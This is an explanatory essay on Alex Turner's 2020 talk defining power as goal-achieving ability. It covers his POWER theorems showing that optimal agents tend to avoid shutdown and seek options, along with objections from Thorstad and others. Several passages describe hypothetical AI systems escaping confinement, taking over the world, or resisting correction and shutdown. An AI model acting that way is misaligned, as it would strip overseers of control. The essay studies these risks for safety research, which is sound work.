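# Alex Turner's "Power as Easily Exploitable Opportunities" and the intuitive notion of power

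## The 2020 talk and the ideas it starts from

"Power as Easily Exploitable Opportunities" is a short talk by Alex Turner, a researcher in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want from them. Turner argues that a person's power depends on how well they could achieve many different goals with the opportunities they can find. This differs from how well a perfect decision-maker would do in the same position, which Turner considers a poor guide to what people mean when they call someone powerful.

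Turner gave the talk online on Sunday 28 June 2020, while he was a doctoral student at Oregon State University. Three other authors from LessWrong, a discussion site that hosts much of the early writing on AI alignment, were also on the programme. In their announcement, *Sunday June 28*, the organisers asked each speaker to present one core idea well in three to five minutes. David Lambert edited the transcript, in which Turner appears under his username, TurnTrout, and takes questions from four listeners. LessWrong published it on 1 August. It received five comments, while Daniel Kokotajlo's talk from the same session received thirty-one. Turner gave no proofs, since the talk was too short for them. He proposed a definition and relied on work he had done elsewhere.

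Turner placed the talk in his series *The Causes of Power-seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, most of which is mathematical. The talk opens the series on his own website. In the LessWrong version, which has fourteen posts, it comes second, after a 2019 post called *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*. The LessWrong order is probably better for newcomers, because Turner spent much of the talk revising a formal definition that he had no time to explain. Readers often group the talk instead with "Reframing Impact", an earlier illustrated series in which Turner asked why some events matter so much to people. That series also presents attainable utility preservation, a method that penalises an AI for changing its ability to achieve goals other than its assigned one.

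### A small world with one fork

That definition belongs to the theory of Markov decision processes (MDPs). An MDP models a world as a set of states, the actions available in each state, and the probability that each action leads from one state to the next.

A traveller stands at a fork. The left road leads to a village, and the right road leads to a railway station with trains to three cities. The traveller can't turn back, and stays permanently in the village or city where the journey ends. The six states are the fork, the station, the village and the three cities. Taking a road or a train is an action. A policy is a rule that fixes what the traveller does in every state, for example "go right, then take the train to the second city".

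Nothing so far makes one policy better than another. For that the model needs a reward function, which gives each state a number and stands for a goal. Say that the village is worth 0.6 per day, the cities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, and the fork and the station nothing. The model also needs a discount rate, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much future reward counts. With a discount rate of 0.9, tomorrow's reward counts at nine tenths of its size, the next day's at 0.81, and so on down. The optimal value of a state is the largest discounted total that any policy can collect from there:

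$$V^*_R(s,\gamma)=\max_{\pi}\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t R(s_t)$$

Here $s$ is the starting state, $\gamma$ the discount rate, $R$ the reward function and $s_t$ the state that policy $\pi$ reaches after $t$ days. From the fork, with a discount rate of 0.9, the village yields 0.6 × 9 = 5.4. The best city gives more reward per day but takes a day longer to reach, and yields 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29. The optimal policy is therefore to go right, and the optimal value of the fork is 7.29. An impatient traveller with a discount rate of 0.5 gets 0.6 from the village and only 0.45 from the best city, and should go left. The best choice changes at a discount rate of two thirds. Turner calls agents with a discount rate close to 1 "farsighted", and most of his early results concern them.

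Turner has since come to object to equating reward functions with goals. In a note he added to the 2019 post in May 2023, he called the post correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment", because it gives an unrealistic picture of what reward does when people train an AI system. His objection applies to predictions about trained systems. It matters much less for a talk about what the word "power" means, where a reward function is only needed as a way to write down a goal.

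### Why different goals call for the same steps

Most goals give the traveller a reason to go to the station, even though it is worth nothing to them in itself. Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently from between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. A very farsighted traveller wants to end up in the best of the four final places. Three of the four lie beyond the station, so going right is optimal for three quarters of all reward functions. A traveller who cares only about the next day compares just the village and the station, so each direction is optimal for half of all reward functions.

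Writers on AI call this pattern, in which many different final goals make the same intermediate steps useful, instrumental convergence. The idea predates the mathematics and appears in *The Basic AI Drives*, where Stephen Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. His list includes improving themselves, protecting themselves, acquiring resources, and protecting their goals from modification, though he allowed that some exceptional systems would want their goals changed.

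The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gave the thesis its usual form in *The Superintelligent Will*. He called an instrumental value convergent if attaining it would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, across a wide range of final goals and situations. Many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue such values. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. He observed that people have no drive to file their tax returns, even though filing them serves nearly all their other aims.

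Bostrom qualified the thesis. Gathering more resources may not be worth the effort for an agent that has no easy way to get them, or whose rivals have already taken what was available. An agent also has to recognise that a step would help before taking it, and Bostrom expected more intelligent agents to recognise more such steps. A superintelligent agent might pursue familiar ends through plans that no human would think of, perhaps using undiscovered physical phenomena. Bostrom had thus distinguished the opportunities that exist from those a given agent can recognise before Turner made the gap between them the subject of his talk.

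Yann LeCun and Anthony Zador, both prominent AI researchers, rejected this line of thought in 2019. They wrote that AI never had to evolve and so never developed the survival instinct that leads to an impulse to dominate others. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power*, replied that no instinct is needed, since the tendency to seek power comes from the structure of the decision problem. The fork example gives this limited support, because the traveller has no fondness for stations. But their argument covers only agents that act optimally, and they warned that the policies AI systems learn in realistic tasks are rarely optimal.

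Turner became interested in power because he wanted to explain why the AI failures people imagine are so often catastrophes. In the talk, he said that people new to alignment tend to think an AI with a strange goal will do strange things and that its makers will then fix it. That view doesn't explain the catastrophes. Turner's answer is the catastrophic convergence conjecture, which holds that if an AI with unaligned goals causes a catastrophe, the reason is power-seeking. His examples were an AI that escapes from confinement, one that takes over the world, and one that merely refuses correction or shutdown. In each case, the AI is trying to become more capable of achieving its goal.

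The spoken version is stronger than the one Turner had written down earlier that year, which holds only that unaligned goals *tend* to have catastrophic optimal policies because of power-seeking incentives. He admitted exceptions. A goal best served by doing nothing is unaligned but harmless, a goal of hurting people is catastrophic even without power-seeking, and an AI that mismanages an electricity grid could set off a war by accident. The first part of the argument for the conjecture is that humanity can still build a good future as long as it keeps control over that future, so a true catastrophe has to involve losing control. The second part, which Turner said he was fairly sure of, is that an agent realistically has a reason to take control away from people only when it can use that control for its own ends. Neither part is a theorem. The conjecture is about single capable agents in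 a world they share with others, so it doesn't cover Tic-Tac-Toe programs or harms that build up from many systems at once.

Power-seeking can explain catastrophe only if "power" has a definite meaning. Turner also had a practical reason to define it, since he thought it might be important to judge AI designs by how much they respect human power in particular. That requires a measure that gives sensible answers for humans, who are far from perfect decision-makers.

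### Four accounts of power

Turner mentioned one account, which he attributed to earlier thinkers, only to contrast it with his own. It treats power as the ability to cause outcomes, so an agent has more power if its actions are necessary or sufficient, or both, for a wider range of outcomes. At the fork, this is roughly the number of places the traveller can reach. Turner did not argue against this account at length, but said he found it better to think about goals.

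Turner's own definition of power is the ability to achieve goals in general, which he linked to what philosophers call a dispositional notion of power, or "power-to". His source is Faridun Sattarov's *Power and Technology*, which sets out four views of power: episodic, dispositional, systemic and constitutive. Episodic power is power over someone. Dispositional power is a capacity that its owner has even when not using it. Sattarov's example, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, is literacy, which a person has even when asleep. Systemic power belongs to networks and institutions, and constitutive power creates the conditions that make action possible.

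Turner's definition is broader than Sattarov's in that it allows any goal, whereas Sattarov has in mind the capacity to bring about morally or socially significant outcomes. It is also an odd starting point for someone worried about AI takeover, which is a matter of power *over* people. Competition connects the power to achieve goals with power over people, because most goals need resources, and an agent that gathers enough of them for itself leaves others less able to get what they want. The definition doesn't guarantee that this happens, so the conjecture depends on a further claim about the world.

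To turn the ability to achieve goals into a number, Turner used average optimal value. Take a state, work out how well a perfect agent would do from there for one reward function, repeat this for every reward function in some large collection, and average the results:

$$V^*_{\text{avg}}(s,\gamma)=\mathbb{E}_{R}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma)\right]$$

Turner and colleagues gave a second reason why this quantity is sensible. In their example, an agent receives a new task from time to time, drawn from a known range, and has as much free time as it likes between tasks. If it can get from any state to any other, the best use of its free time is to go to the state with the highest average optimal value and wait there.

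If the traveller is very farsighted and rewards are again random between 0 and 1, a traveller already in the village, with no choices left, averages 1/2 per day. At the station, where three cities are open, the average is 3/4, the expected maximum of three random draws. At the fork, where all four final places are open, it is 4/5. Each extra option adds less than the one before, with the second adding 1/6 and the fourth only 1/20. Turner's formal measure, which he writes as POWER, is a rescaled version of this average.

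An average needs a rule for how much weight each goal gets, and one of the listeners, habryka, questioned Turner about this rule. Someone who samples only strange goals, such as hating being able to do things, will find agents that want to shut themselves off and none that seek power. Turner answered that he used a neutral distribution, which favours no state in advance, and that this should recover the normal notion of power in a world with finitely many states. That is a reasonable answer for the fork, but it is less clear what "neutral" means when there are infinitely many possible goals, and Turner conceded that his theorems did not cover that case.

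The last account still averages over goals, but it replaces the optimal policy with a decision-making algorithm, for instance one about as capable as a human. The algorithm takes in a history of observations and a goal and produces a policy. Power relative to that algorithm is how well it would do on average, in the current situation, if someone gave it many different goals. Turner moved to this account because average optimal value is still high for someone a dozen soldiers are about to shoot. Suppose the station has a locked gate that opens with a long code the traveller can't work out. Some sequence of keypresses opens it, so for most goals the optimal policy still goes through the gate, and the average optimal value of the fork is still 4/5 per day. But a traveller with human abilities ends up in the village whatever the goal, and averages 1/2 per day.

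## What imagined cases show about the everyday sense of power

In Turner's example, a dozen soldiers are about to shoot you, and anyone watching would say that you have no power left. The average optimal value of your position is how well you could achieve a goal by following the best policy for it, averaged over many goals. The policies available to you include every sequence of muscle movements your body could carry out. In the talk, Turner supposed that some strange series of twitches would incapacitate the soldiers just because they were looking at you, since human brains are not secure systems. If so, the best policy for becoming a concert pianist is to make those twitches and then practise the piano. The best policy for almost any other goal starts with the same twitches, so your average optimal value is nearly as high as it would be without the soldiers.

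The problem arises because average optimal value uses the best possible action sequence for each goal before averaging over goals. Suppose you can set each of twenty muscles in one of five ways at each of ten moments. That makes 5²⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁴⁰, possible sequences. If even one lets you escape, the calculation uses it, however hopeless it would be to search for it. If a life after escape is worth 100 on average and death is worth 0, your average optimal value is 100, but a person with no idea which sequence works gets practically 0, whatever their goals. Turner saw two possible responses. Either your power is lower in some sense that average optimal value doesn't capture, or what people have in mind when they feel powerful is wholly subjective.

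Some readers doubted that such twitches exist. Below the LessWrong copy of TurnTrout's talk, one commenter replied only "What?" Another commenter pointed to epilepsy and thought it would be surprising if there were no way to disable a given person's brain just by having them look at you. A third called the idea plausible but hesitated to call it probable. The argument doesn't depend on the biology, because it needs only a winning plan that nobody in your position could find. Suppose the soldiers have orders to lower their rifles if they hear a password of twelve random words. A winning plan now certainly exists, and you are physically capable of carrying it out, but you are as powerless as before.

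### Fixing the agent and varying the goal

Turner's fix replaces the question "how well could I achieve a bunch of different goals?" with "how well could I achieve many goals?" The wording is almost identical, but the stress apparently moves from "could" to "I".

The second question is about power relative to an algorithm, so the agent and its history of observations stay fixed and only the goal changes. In front of the soldiers, a human-level algorithm might plead, run or offer a bribe, depending on the goal, and nearly all of these attempts fail. The twitches don't count because they are not what Turner called a "cognitively accessible" opportunity.

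Turner thought this also made sense of power in a universe where everyone will ever take only one course of action. It is hard to say what such people could have done instead, but there is still a fact about what their algorithm would have produced if given a different goal. This idea is closely related to what philosophers call the conditional analysis of ability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010), that analysis holds that a person is able to do something if and only if they would do it if they tried. David Hume wrote in a similar spirit about liberty in 1748.

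### A lottery ticket and two bad chess players

A sceptic might dismiss the soldiers case because it is so strange. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, first posted in 2019 and published in 2021) gives a more ordinary example. There is a policy under which you choose the winning lottery ticket, yet it seems wrong to say that you have the power to win the lottery with high probability.

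They also built a small world in which a perfect agent and a limited one have more power in different positions. The agent starts by going left or right. On the left, half of the available actions lead to one final state and half to another. On the right there are three final states, but two of them can each be reached by only one action, out of a number of actions with ten billion zeros. Every other action leads to the third. If rewards are random between 0 and 1, a perfect agent averages 2/3 on the left and 3/4 on the right, so it has more power on the right. An agent that learns by trial and error will almost certainly never find those two actions, so it averages 2/3 on the left and only 1/2 on the right. This is a stronger objection to average optimal value than the soldiers example, because it shows that the measure can rank positions wrongly as well as overstate power. Turner and colleagues'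 formula for a limited agent's power replaces the optimal policy with the best policy the agent knows about.

A third case is a chess game between two beginners. Chess is a constant-sum game, meaning that the players' rewards always add up to the same total. In *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, a project that Turner supervised, Stavrianos proved that the players' POWER in such a game adds up to at least that total, and to exactly that total only when each player already responds as well as possible to the others. Perfect play would easily beat either beginner, so both count as able to win.

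If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, each beginner has a POWER of 1, although their actual rewards must add up to 0. When Turner described this result on Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP, Filan found it weird that everyone is powerful as long as everyone plays badly. Stavrianos explains that a player who improves gives the opponent fewer mistakes to exploit. POWER here measures how much a perfect opponent could gain from each player's mistakes, but a beginner isn't skilled enough to gain that much. Measured by what they can achieve with their own skill, two evenly matched beginners average 0 each, which is much closer to what people would say about them.

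In the same interview, Turner said he would be surprised to find an easy trick for ruling the world, or for becoming president within a week, because so many people want power that someone would already have used it. If he is right, the remaining opportunities in a competitive world are mostly ones that people can't find. Average optimal value counts these opportunities, but the everyday sense of power leaves them out.

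### Missing facts and missing computation

A less drastic repair would keep the perfect reasoner but give it only your information. It would see the soldiers but could only guess the password. In the lottery, it would have the same tiny chance as everyone else. This repair is attractive because it requires a record of what a person has observed but no model of how people think.

This repair fails for a safe that opens when someone types in the two prime factors of a number printed on its door. If the number is 8,633, a patient person can find 89 and 97 with pencil and paper. But suppose the number has thousands of digits, and neither you nor any computer you can get hold of could factor it in a lifetime. You have all the information you need, because the factors follow from the number by arithmetic, but you lack the computation to find them. A perfect reasoner with exactly your information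 would open the safe at once, so the repair counts you as able to open it, and hardly anyone would agree.

Turner's version gets the lottery and the safe right because a human-level algorithm is limited both in what it has observed and in what it can work out. Both limits apply in the soldiers case, since you don't know the details of the soldiers' brains and couldn't calculate the right twitches even if you did.

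Philosophers and logicians have discussed much of this in their own terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Mele's distinction between simple and intentional ability. Someone who rolls a six with a fair die was able to do so in the simple sense, but had no control over the result. *Doing Without Action Types* (Duijf, Broersen and colleagues, 2021) separates a causal sense of ability from an epistemic one, which requires knowledge. A person who has to draw the queen of diamonds from a face-down pack can pick the right card, but doesn't know which card it is. *Ability and knowledge* (Kuncová, Broersen and colleagues, 2025) adds that someone can know that they are able to guarantee a result and still not know how. At the safe, you know that you are able to open it, because some code works and you can type any code, but you don't know how.

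The safe is still awkward for logical treatments of this kind. Logicians usually represent knowledge with standard epistemic logic, in which an agent knows everything that follows from what it knows, so the agent knows the factors. Turner's appeal to an algorithm avoids this idealisation, which is probably its main advantage over an account based only on knowledge.

A closer match is the "success view" in Jaster's *Agents' Abilities* (2020). In simplified form, a person has an ability if they succeed in a high enough proportion of the relevant possible situations in which they intend to. Like Turner, Jaster keeps the person fixed, supplies the aim and measures how often the person succeeds. But Jaster varies the situation for one action, while Turner varies the goal within one situation. The two accounts can therefore give different results for a pianist in front of a firing squad. The pianist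 still has what philosophers call the general ability to play, just as a tennis player far from any court still has the general ability to serve. A specific ability also requires the right circumstances, such as standing at the line with a ball and racquet. Turner's revised notion concerns specific abilities, so it fits less neatly with Sattarov's example of the literate sleeper.

### Doubts about the algorithm

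In the questions after the talk, habryka asked about the weighting of goals, Rob Miles asked about how power can change over time, and Filan and Ben Pace questioned the algorithm. Filan accepted that a learning algorithm takes in a goal and a history. But most agents are the product of a learning algorithm that has finished running. A system that has trained on an Atari game and now just plays it has no obvious place to enter a goal. There may be one somewhere in its neural network, and changing a few bits might make it play differently, but nobody can simply give it another goal and see what it does.

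Turner replied that the split between algorithm and goal may not be literally true of a person either, but is still a useful abstraction for understanding what people think of as power. He agreed that the problem would be serious for anyone who wanted to implement the measure, but said that the measure was more of a conceptual tool for now.

That is a fair defence of the talk, because people routinely ask what someone could achieve if they wanted to. But it doesn't help much with the Atari player, because retraining it on a new goal would measure the power of the training process, not the trained player. An AI system that takes its task from a written instruction is closer to Turner's picture, since a user can give the same system many tasks without retraining it.

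A similar difficulty arises with humans. The philosopher Keith Lehrer imagined a man with a pathological aversion to red sweets, perhaps because they remind him of blood. He would take one if he chose to, but he is unable to choose to. Philosophers use the case against the conditional analysis, and it also works against Turner's repair. If the man's algorithm were given the goal of eating red sweets, it would do well, so by Turner's measure he has an ability that he in fact lacks. One could answer that the aversion is part of the algorithm and should stay in place when the goal changes. But then someone has to decide which parts of a mind are goals, and Filan doubted that this could be done cleanly for a trained network.

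Pace thought that a lot depended on the word "attainable". He had no good way to define which solutions a human or an AI system could find. At some point an AI might cross a threshold and realise that it could start taking more control of the world, and Pace didn't know how to measure when that becomes attainable.

Turner first suggested an algorithm about as intelligent as a human, judged either by common sense or by the Legg–Hutter metric, which scores an agent by how well it does across a very wide range of environments. But two algorithms with the same overall score can find quite different plans if one is good at chess and the other at talking to soldiers. When Pace pressed him, Turner suggested giving the algorithm only a certain amount of history and making it stop searching after a certain time. These limits correspond to the information missing in the lottery and the computation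 missing in the safe, but that leaves open where to set them. With 8,633 on the door, a person can open the safe in an hour but probably not in five seconds. Turner said he didn't have clean answers yet.

Findability may come in degrees. *The Priority of the Epistemic* uses Scheall's term "epistemic burden" for all the facts and know-how a person must still learn to reach an objective deliberately and not by luck. The burden is small for an unlocked door and enormous for the twitches, and Turner's measure doesn't need a sharp line between them if most goals depend on plans near one end or the other. But the position of the line matters a great deal in the cases that worried Pace, where an AI is close to discovering how to take control.

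### How much the cases can settle

One clear counterexample is enough to show that average optimal value is not what people ordinarily mean by power. It is harder to use cases to support a particular replacement. A child and a general would both die in front of the soldiers, so the example doesn't show which algorithm to use. People's intuitions differ about other cases, such as a prisoner who has never tried the cell door and doesn't know it is unlocked. The prisoner has the power to leave by Turner's measure, since a person who wanted to get out would try the door sooner or later, but many people would hesitate to call this prisoner powerful.

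On AXRP, Turner also pointed out that the French *pouvoir* means both "to be able" and "power", which supports the link between power and ability. This doesn't show whether being able to do something requires knowing how, especially since French has another verb, *savoir*, for learned skills such as swimming.

Jaster opens with a remark from the philosopher Peter Morriss's book on power that anyone who wants to construct an account of power first needs to know what it is supposed to be an account of. Turner wanted his account to capture what people mean when they call someone powerful and to help explain why a misaligned AI would be dangerous. The cases bear mostly on the first aim, and they are persuasive because human abilities are limited. The perfect agent remains relevant to the second aim because no algorithm can exceed its average, but better algorithms can approach it. If an AI system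 were good enough to compute the twitches, the soldiers would make little difference to its power, and average optimal value would be a nearly correct measure of that power.

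## What the theorems prove, and for which definition of power

Turner's theorems concern POWER, a rescaled form of average optimal value. In their 2021 paper, Turner and colleagues defined it as

$$\mathrm{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal D}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right]$$

Here $\mathcal D$ is a collection of reward functions, each with a weight. Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for the current state, which the agent can't change. The fraction in front turns the total into an average per step. Rewards from the next step onwards have weights $\gamma$, $\gamma^2$ and so on, which add up to $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, and multiplying by the fraction cancels that sum. Without it, the total would usually grow without limit as the discount rate $\gamma$ approached 1.

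In the traveller's world, the village and the station have the same POWER at every discount rate. But the fork's POWER falls from nearly 4/5 for a very farsighted traveller to about 2/3 for one who cares only about tomorrow and so compares the village with the station.

An action seeks POWER relative to another action if it leads, on average, to states with more POWER. Going right at the fork therefore seeks POWER compared with going left. The label applies to single actions. In *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, Turner imagined a clown who seeks POWER by stealing millions from organised crime and then loses it by burning the money.

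### Counting goals by swapping rewards

After Turner's talk, habryka asked how to weight the goals, and Turner proposed a neutral distribution. His early theorems assumed that every state's reward was drawn independently from the same distribution, but by July 2021 he no longer needed that assumption. The newer theorems work with any reward function, even one that favours being switched off, and count its variants.

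The variants of a reward function come from rearranging its numbers among the states in every possible way. If the village is worth 0.9 and the three cities 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2, a farsighted traveller goes left. There are 24 ways to arrange these four numbers over the four final places. The 0.9 is in the village in 6 of them and in a city beyond the station in the other 18, so going right is optimal for three quarters of the variants. In the 2021 paper, a comparison holds for "most" reward functions if, for every reward function, at least as many of its variants favour the comparison as go against it.

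This is a better answer to habryka than the neutral distribution. For every goal of being switched off, there are variants that value some other state just as much. But counting variants means choosing to weight them equally, and Turner and colleagues conceded in a footnote that people may be more likely to specify some variants than others. Their "most" also includes an even split. To rule out the reverse comparison, they need the side with more options to have an extra option that is uniquely best for some goal.

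### More options, and avoiding shutdown

The first main result is that states with more options have more POWER for most reward functions. An option here is a full pattern of how often and how soon the agent will visit each state. One state has more options than another if, after some relabelling of states, its patterns include all of the other's and at least one more. Under this definition, the result holds at every discount rate.

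That condition is hard to meet. Even the fork fails it, because the traveller reaches the village a day sooner than any city. For an agent that cares only about its long-run average reward, a weaker condition is enough. It concerns only the places or cycles where the agent can end up, so the fork meets it.

The paper's example has a starting point with three exits, which lead to permanent shutdown, a left room and a right room. Each room has two spots. In the right room the agent can settle in either spot, but in the left room it can settle in only one and visit the other at most every second step. For a farsighted agent with random rewards, POWER is 1/2 after shutdown, 7/12 in the left room and 2/3 in the right room.

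The other main result is that an agent maximising its long-run average reward tends not to end up in any one particular final state if it could settle in several others. Models usually represent shutdown as a single state that the agent can't leave, so the agent does better to avoid it under most reward functions. In Pac-Man, death leads to one "game over" state, while staying alive allows thousands of other long-run patterns. Dodging the ghosts is therefore better under most reward functions, although hardly any of them resemble the game's real score.

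The definition of POWER does not guarantee that optimal agents seek it. Turner and colleagues gave a counterexample in which one action leads to a POWER of 3/4 and another to 2/3, yet the first is optimal for only a third of goals. The same numbers arise on a map where a traveller chooses between two roads. The north road leads to an inn, where the traveller can stay for good or go on the next day to a junction. The north-east road leads straight to the junction, which has roads to two towns. The inn therefore gives access to three final places and the junction to two. But for two thirds of goals one of the towns is the best final place, and going through the inn only delays the traveller by a day. Seeking POWER is a detour for these goals because both roads lead to the same towns. At a fork where the roads lead to entirely separate places, the side with more final places tends both to have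 more POWER and to be optimal for a farsighted agent.

### A formula for the agent's own power

POWER gives the agent credit for the best of all its options, including the winning lottery ticket. In an appendix, the same authors wrote down a version for limited agents, called suboptimal POWER:

$$\mathrm{POWER}^{\mathrm{pol}}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma)=\mathbb{E}_{\substack{R\sim\mathcal D,\\ a\sim \mathrm{pol}(R,\gamma)(s),\\ s'\sim T(s,a)}}\left[\lim_{\gamma^*\to\gamma}(1-\gamma^*)\,V_R^{\mathrm{pol}(R,\gamma)}(s',\gamma^*)\right]$$

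The formula adds $\mathrm{pol}$, a function that takes a reward function and a discount rate and returns the policy this agent would actually follow. That policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, the next state $s'$ is drawn from the transition probabilities $T$, and $V$ is the discounted total reward that the policy collects from $s'$ onward. The factor $(1-\gamma^*)$ again makes this an average per step, and the limit lets the formula cover a discount rate of exactly 1. If $\mathrm{pol}$ always returned an optimal policy, the result would be ordinary POWER. The algorithm in the talk also took a history of observations as input. Here that history is built into $\mathrm{pol}$, so $\mathrm{pol}$ changes when the agent learns something.

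The paper applies the formula to the small world with an astronomical number of actions. A perfect agent has more power on the right in this world, while a limited one has more on the left. On the right, $\mathrm{pol}$ sends the limited agent to the same outcome for every reward function, so suboptimal POWER there is 1/2, compared with 3/4 for ordinary POWER.

Suboptimal POWER also changes when only the agent's knowledge changes. At the starting point, before the choice between left and right, an agent that acts at random averages 1/2. Once it knows how to reach the three findable outcomes, two on the left and one on the right, it averages 3/4. If it knew how to reach all five, it would average 5/6.

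This example also shows that the main theorems do not automatically carry over to suboptimal POWER. They correctly imply that the state on the right has at least as much POWER as the state on the left for most reward functions, but the limited agent is better off on the left. The proofs swap rewards between outcomes and rely on the agent following the reward wherever it moves. If a swap moves the highest reward from an outcome the limited agent can find to one it can't, a perfect agent will still pursue that reward, but the limited agent can't. The theorems are therefore about a different quantity from the one Turner recommended in the talk.

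### Can an agent gain power it already had?

Rob Miles asked Turner how power could change over time. An AI that gets out of its box seems to gain power, but if it already had a good plan for getting out, in a sense it had that power before it got out.

Suppose the box contains one final outcome and has an exit that the agent can't find. Outside are three other outcomes, all easy to reach, and there is no way back in. Rewards are random between 0 and 1, and the agent is farsighted. A perfect agent in the box can reach all four outcomes, so the POWER of being in the box is 4/5. If someone lets the agent out, it loses the outcome inside and POWER falls to 3/4. Suboptimal POWER rises from 1/2 to 3/4, which is much closer to how people would describe a release.

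Turner called this "the big issue" with thinking about power in terms of optimal value. In a world without chance, a perfect farsighted agent never gains POWER, because anything it can reach tomorrow it can already reach today. More generally, an agent with consistent beliefs that is already trying to maximise its power shouldn't expect to gain any. It can still gain some by surprise, for example if someone opens a box it thought was too hard to escape.

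By this measure, Miles was right that an agent with a plan already has the power. If the agent works out where the exit is, its suboptimal POWER rises from 1/2 to 4/5 while it is still in the box, then drops to 3/4 when it leaves. Ben Pace didn't know how to measure the power gained at the moment the agent finds the plan.

### Agents that are not optimal

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that the counting argument needs only a decision procedure that people can redirect by changing its settings, such as its reward function, not an optimal agent. A procedure is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if some swap turns every setting that favours the first set into one that favours the second. Then, among the variants of any setting, at least as many favour the second set as the first. If $n$ different swaps do this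 without ever producing the same variant twice, at least $n$ times as many variants favour the second set as the first.

In a simplified Pac-Man, the player can die, reach a cherry or reach an apple, and these outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Death is best in two of the six orders and a fruit is best in four, so an optimal player survives in twice as many orders as it dies. A player that picks an outcome at random, or one that always picks the outcome with the lowest utility, also counts as retargetable, but a player that walks into the ghost in every order does not.

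Skill matters because it determines what a system can find. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the learning algorithm DQN never gets out of the first room, so no change of reward can send it after treasure elsewhere. Suppose a better algorithm can explore three more rooms, one of which has a sword. If it stays in the first room because the key there has a higher reward than the sword, swapping the two rewards sends it to the sword. This supports the main idea of the talk, since treasure that an algorithm can't find doesn't affect what it learns to do. Turner and Tadepalli speculated that better algorithms will tend to be more retargetable, because people want systems they can train for many tasks.

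They treated retargetability as a property of the training process and power-seeking as a property of the trained policy. This partly answers Daniel Filan's objection about the finished Atari player, because the player itself no longer needs to be able to accept a new goal.

The result depends on whether the procedure chooses by consequences or by the actions themselves. Suppose the player in *Montezuma's Revenge* has five actions and will die unless it climbs down the ladder. A procedure that picks the action with the highest reward attached to it will choose one of the four fatal actions under most settings. The result also keeps the old measure of power. Although the 2022 paper covers many more kinds of agent, it still calls a policy power-seeking when it leads to states with high average optimal value, so it doesn't provide theorems about suboptimal POWER either.

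### Objections to the counting

POWER depends on how we describe the states. Suppose the traveller's world includes a notebook that records every button the traveller presses, even in the village, where the buttons otherwise do nothing. Each sequence of presses then leads to a different state. If every position has the same number of buttons and all these states get independent rewards, then all positions the same number of steps from the start have equal POWER, even if one is in the village and another is at the station.

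Turner accepted this calculation when a reader raised it. He replied that the goals people would give an agent have much more structure than this, and that if those goals don't depend on the notebook, the original ranking comes back. The reader answered that a description of every atom in the world might contain traces of everything the agent had done, so the notebook is not such a strange case. Swapping rewards doesn't help, because the swaps would spread rewards over the pages of the notebook too. Turner's reply seems right for most goals people care about, but it means the theorems need some assumption about what goals are usually about.

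John Wentworth made a related criticism in a review of *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*. The paper's models treat the whole world as one indivisible state, which makes it hard to talk about resources or several agents competing for them. In a real-time strategy game, a few resource counts determine most of what players can do in the long run, so players with very different aims fight over the same resources. Turner agreed with Wentworth.

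In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) criticized the 2021 paper and its use in arguments about existential risk. He separated the claim that power would help with many goals from the claim that agents will pursue it. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people's welfare. An argument for catastrophe must also show that agents will pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. POWER is compatible with wanting to benefit humanity or save the whales. Turner and colleagues only conjectured the step from avoiding shutdown to taking resources from others, so on this point Thorstad is correct about what they proved.

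Thorstad also replaced the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move around in but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, most reward functions make it optimal to go there. So if counting reward functions is a good way to predict what agents will do, adding Dreamland would solve the problem. One could reply that a sophisticated agent would value all these states about equally, but that means giving up the counting, and with it the argument that agents avoid shutdown because it is only one state. This is the notebook problem again, and it is probably Thorstad's best point against the theorems themselves.

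Thorstad's last objection is that an agent acts on the goals it has and not on their variants. An agent that values shutdown at 3, the two spots in the left room at 2 each and those in the right room at 1 each will shut itself down, even though many swaps of these values would make it do something else. The swaps matter only if training could easily have produced those other goals. Thorstad could rob, blackmail or murder an old lady instead of helping her across the street, but adding more crimes to the list doesn't make him more likely to commit one. Counting variants may be reasonable for someone who knows nothing about how a system got its goals. People who train AI systems know something about this, though perhaps not enough to rule out bad variants.

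Turner's own confidence fell for a similar reason. In his doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he predicted that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. In a 2023 note, he called the 2019 post "practically irrelevant to alignment". By then he thought that reward changes a network during training but doesn't guarantee that the network will pursue reward as its goal. Knowing what is optimal for a reward function may then reveal little about the trained system. Turner also conceded to a critic that studying optimal policies had been misguided and that failing to listen had made his work much less useful. He still thought that the theorems show something interesting about goals that a system represents internally and uses to plan. In the 2023 note, he described the work on retargetability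 as more realistic about reward.

### A version without reward functions

The philosopher Christian Tarsney replied to an earlier version of Thorstad's argument, *What power seeking theorems do not show*. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), Tarsney agreed that the existing theorems depend too much on particular assumptions about goals and environments, but tried to save what is right in them. His agents move through finite decision trees and may assign any utilities to the final outcomes, so his model doesn't depend on rewards that add up over time. For Tarsney, an agent has more power if it can choose from a wider range of lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes).

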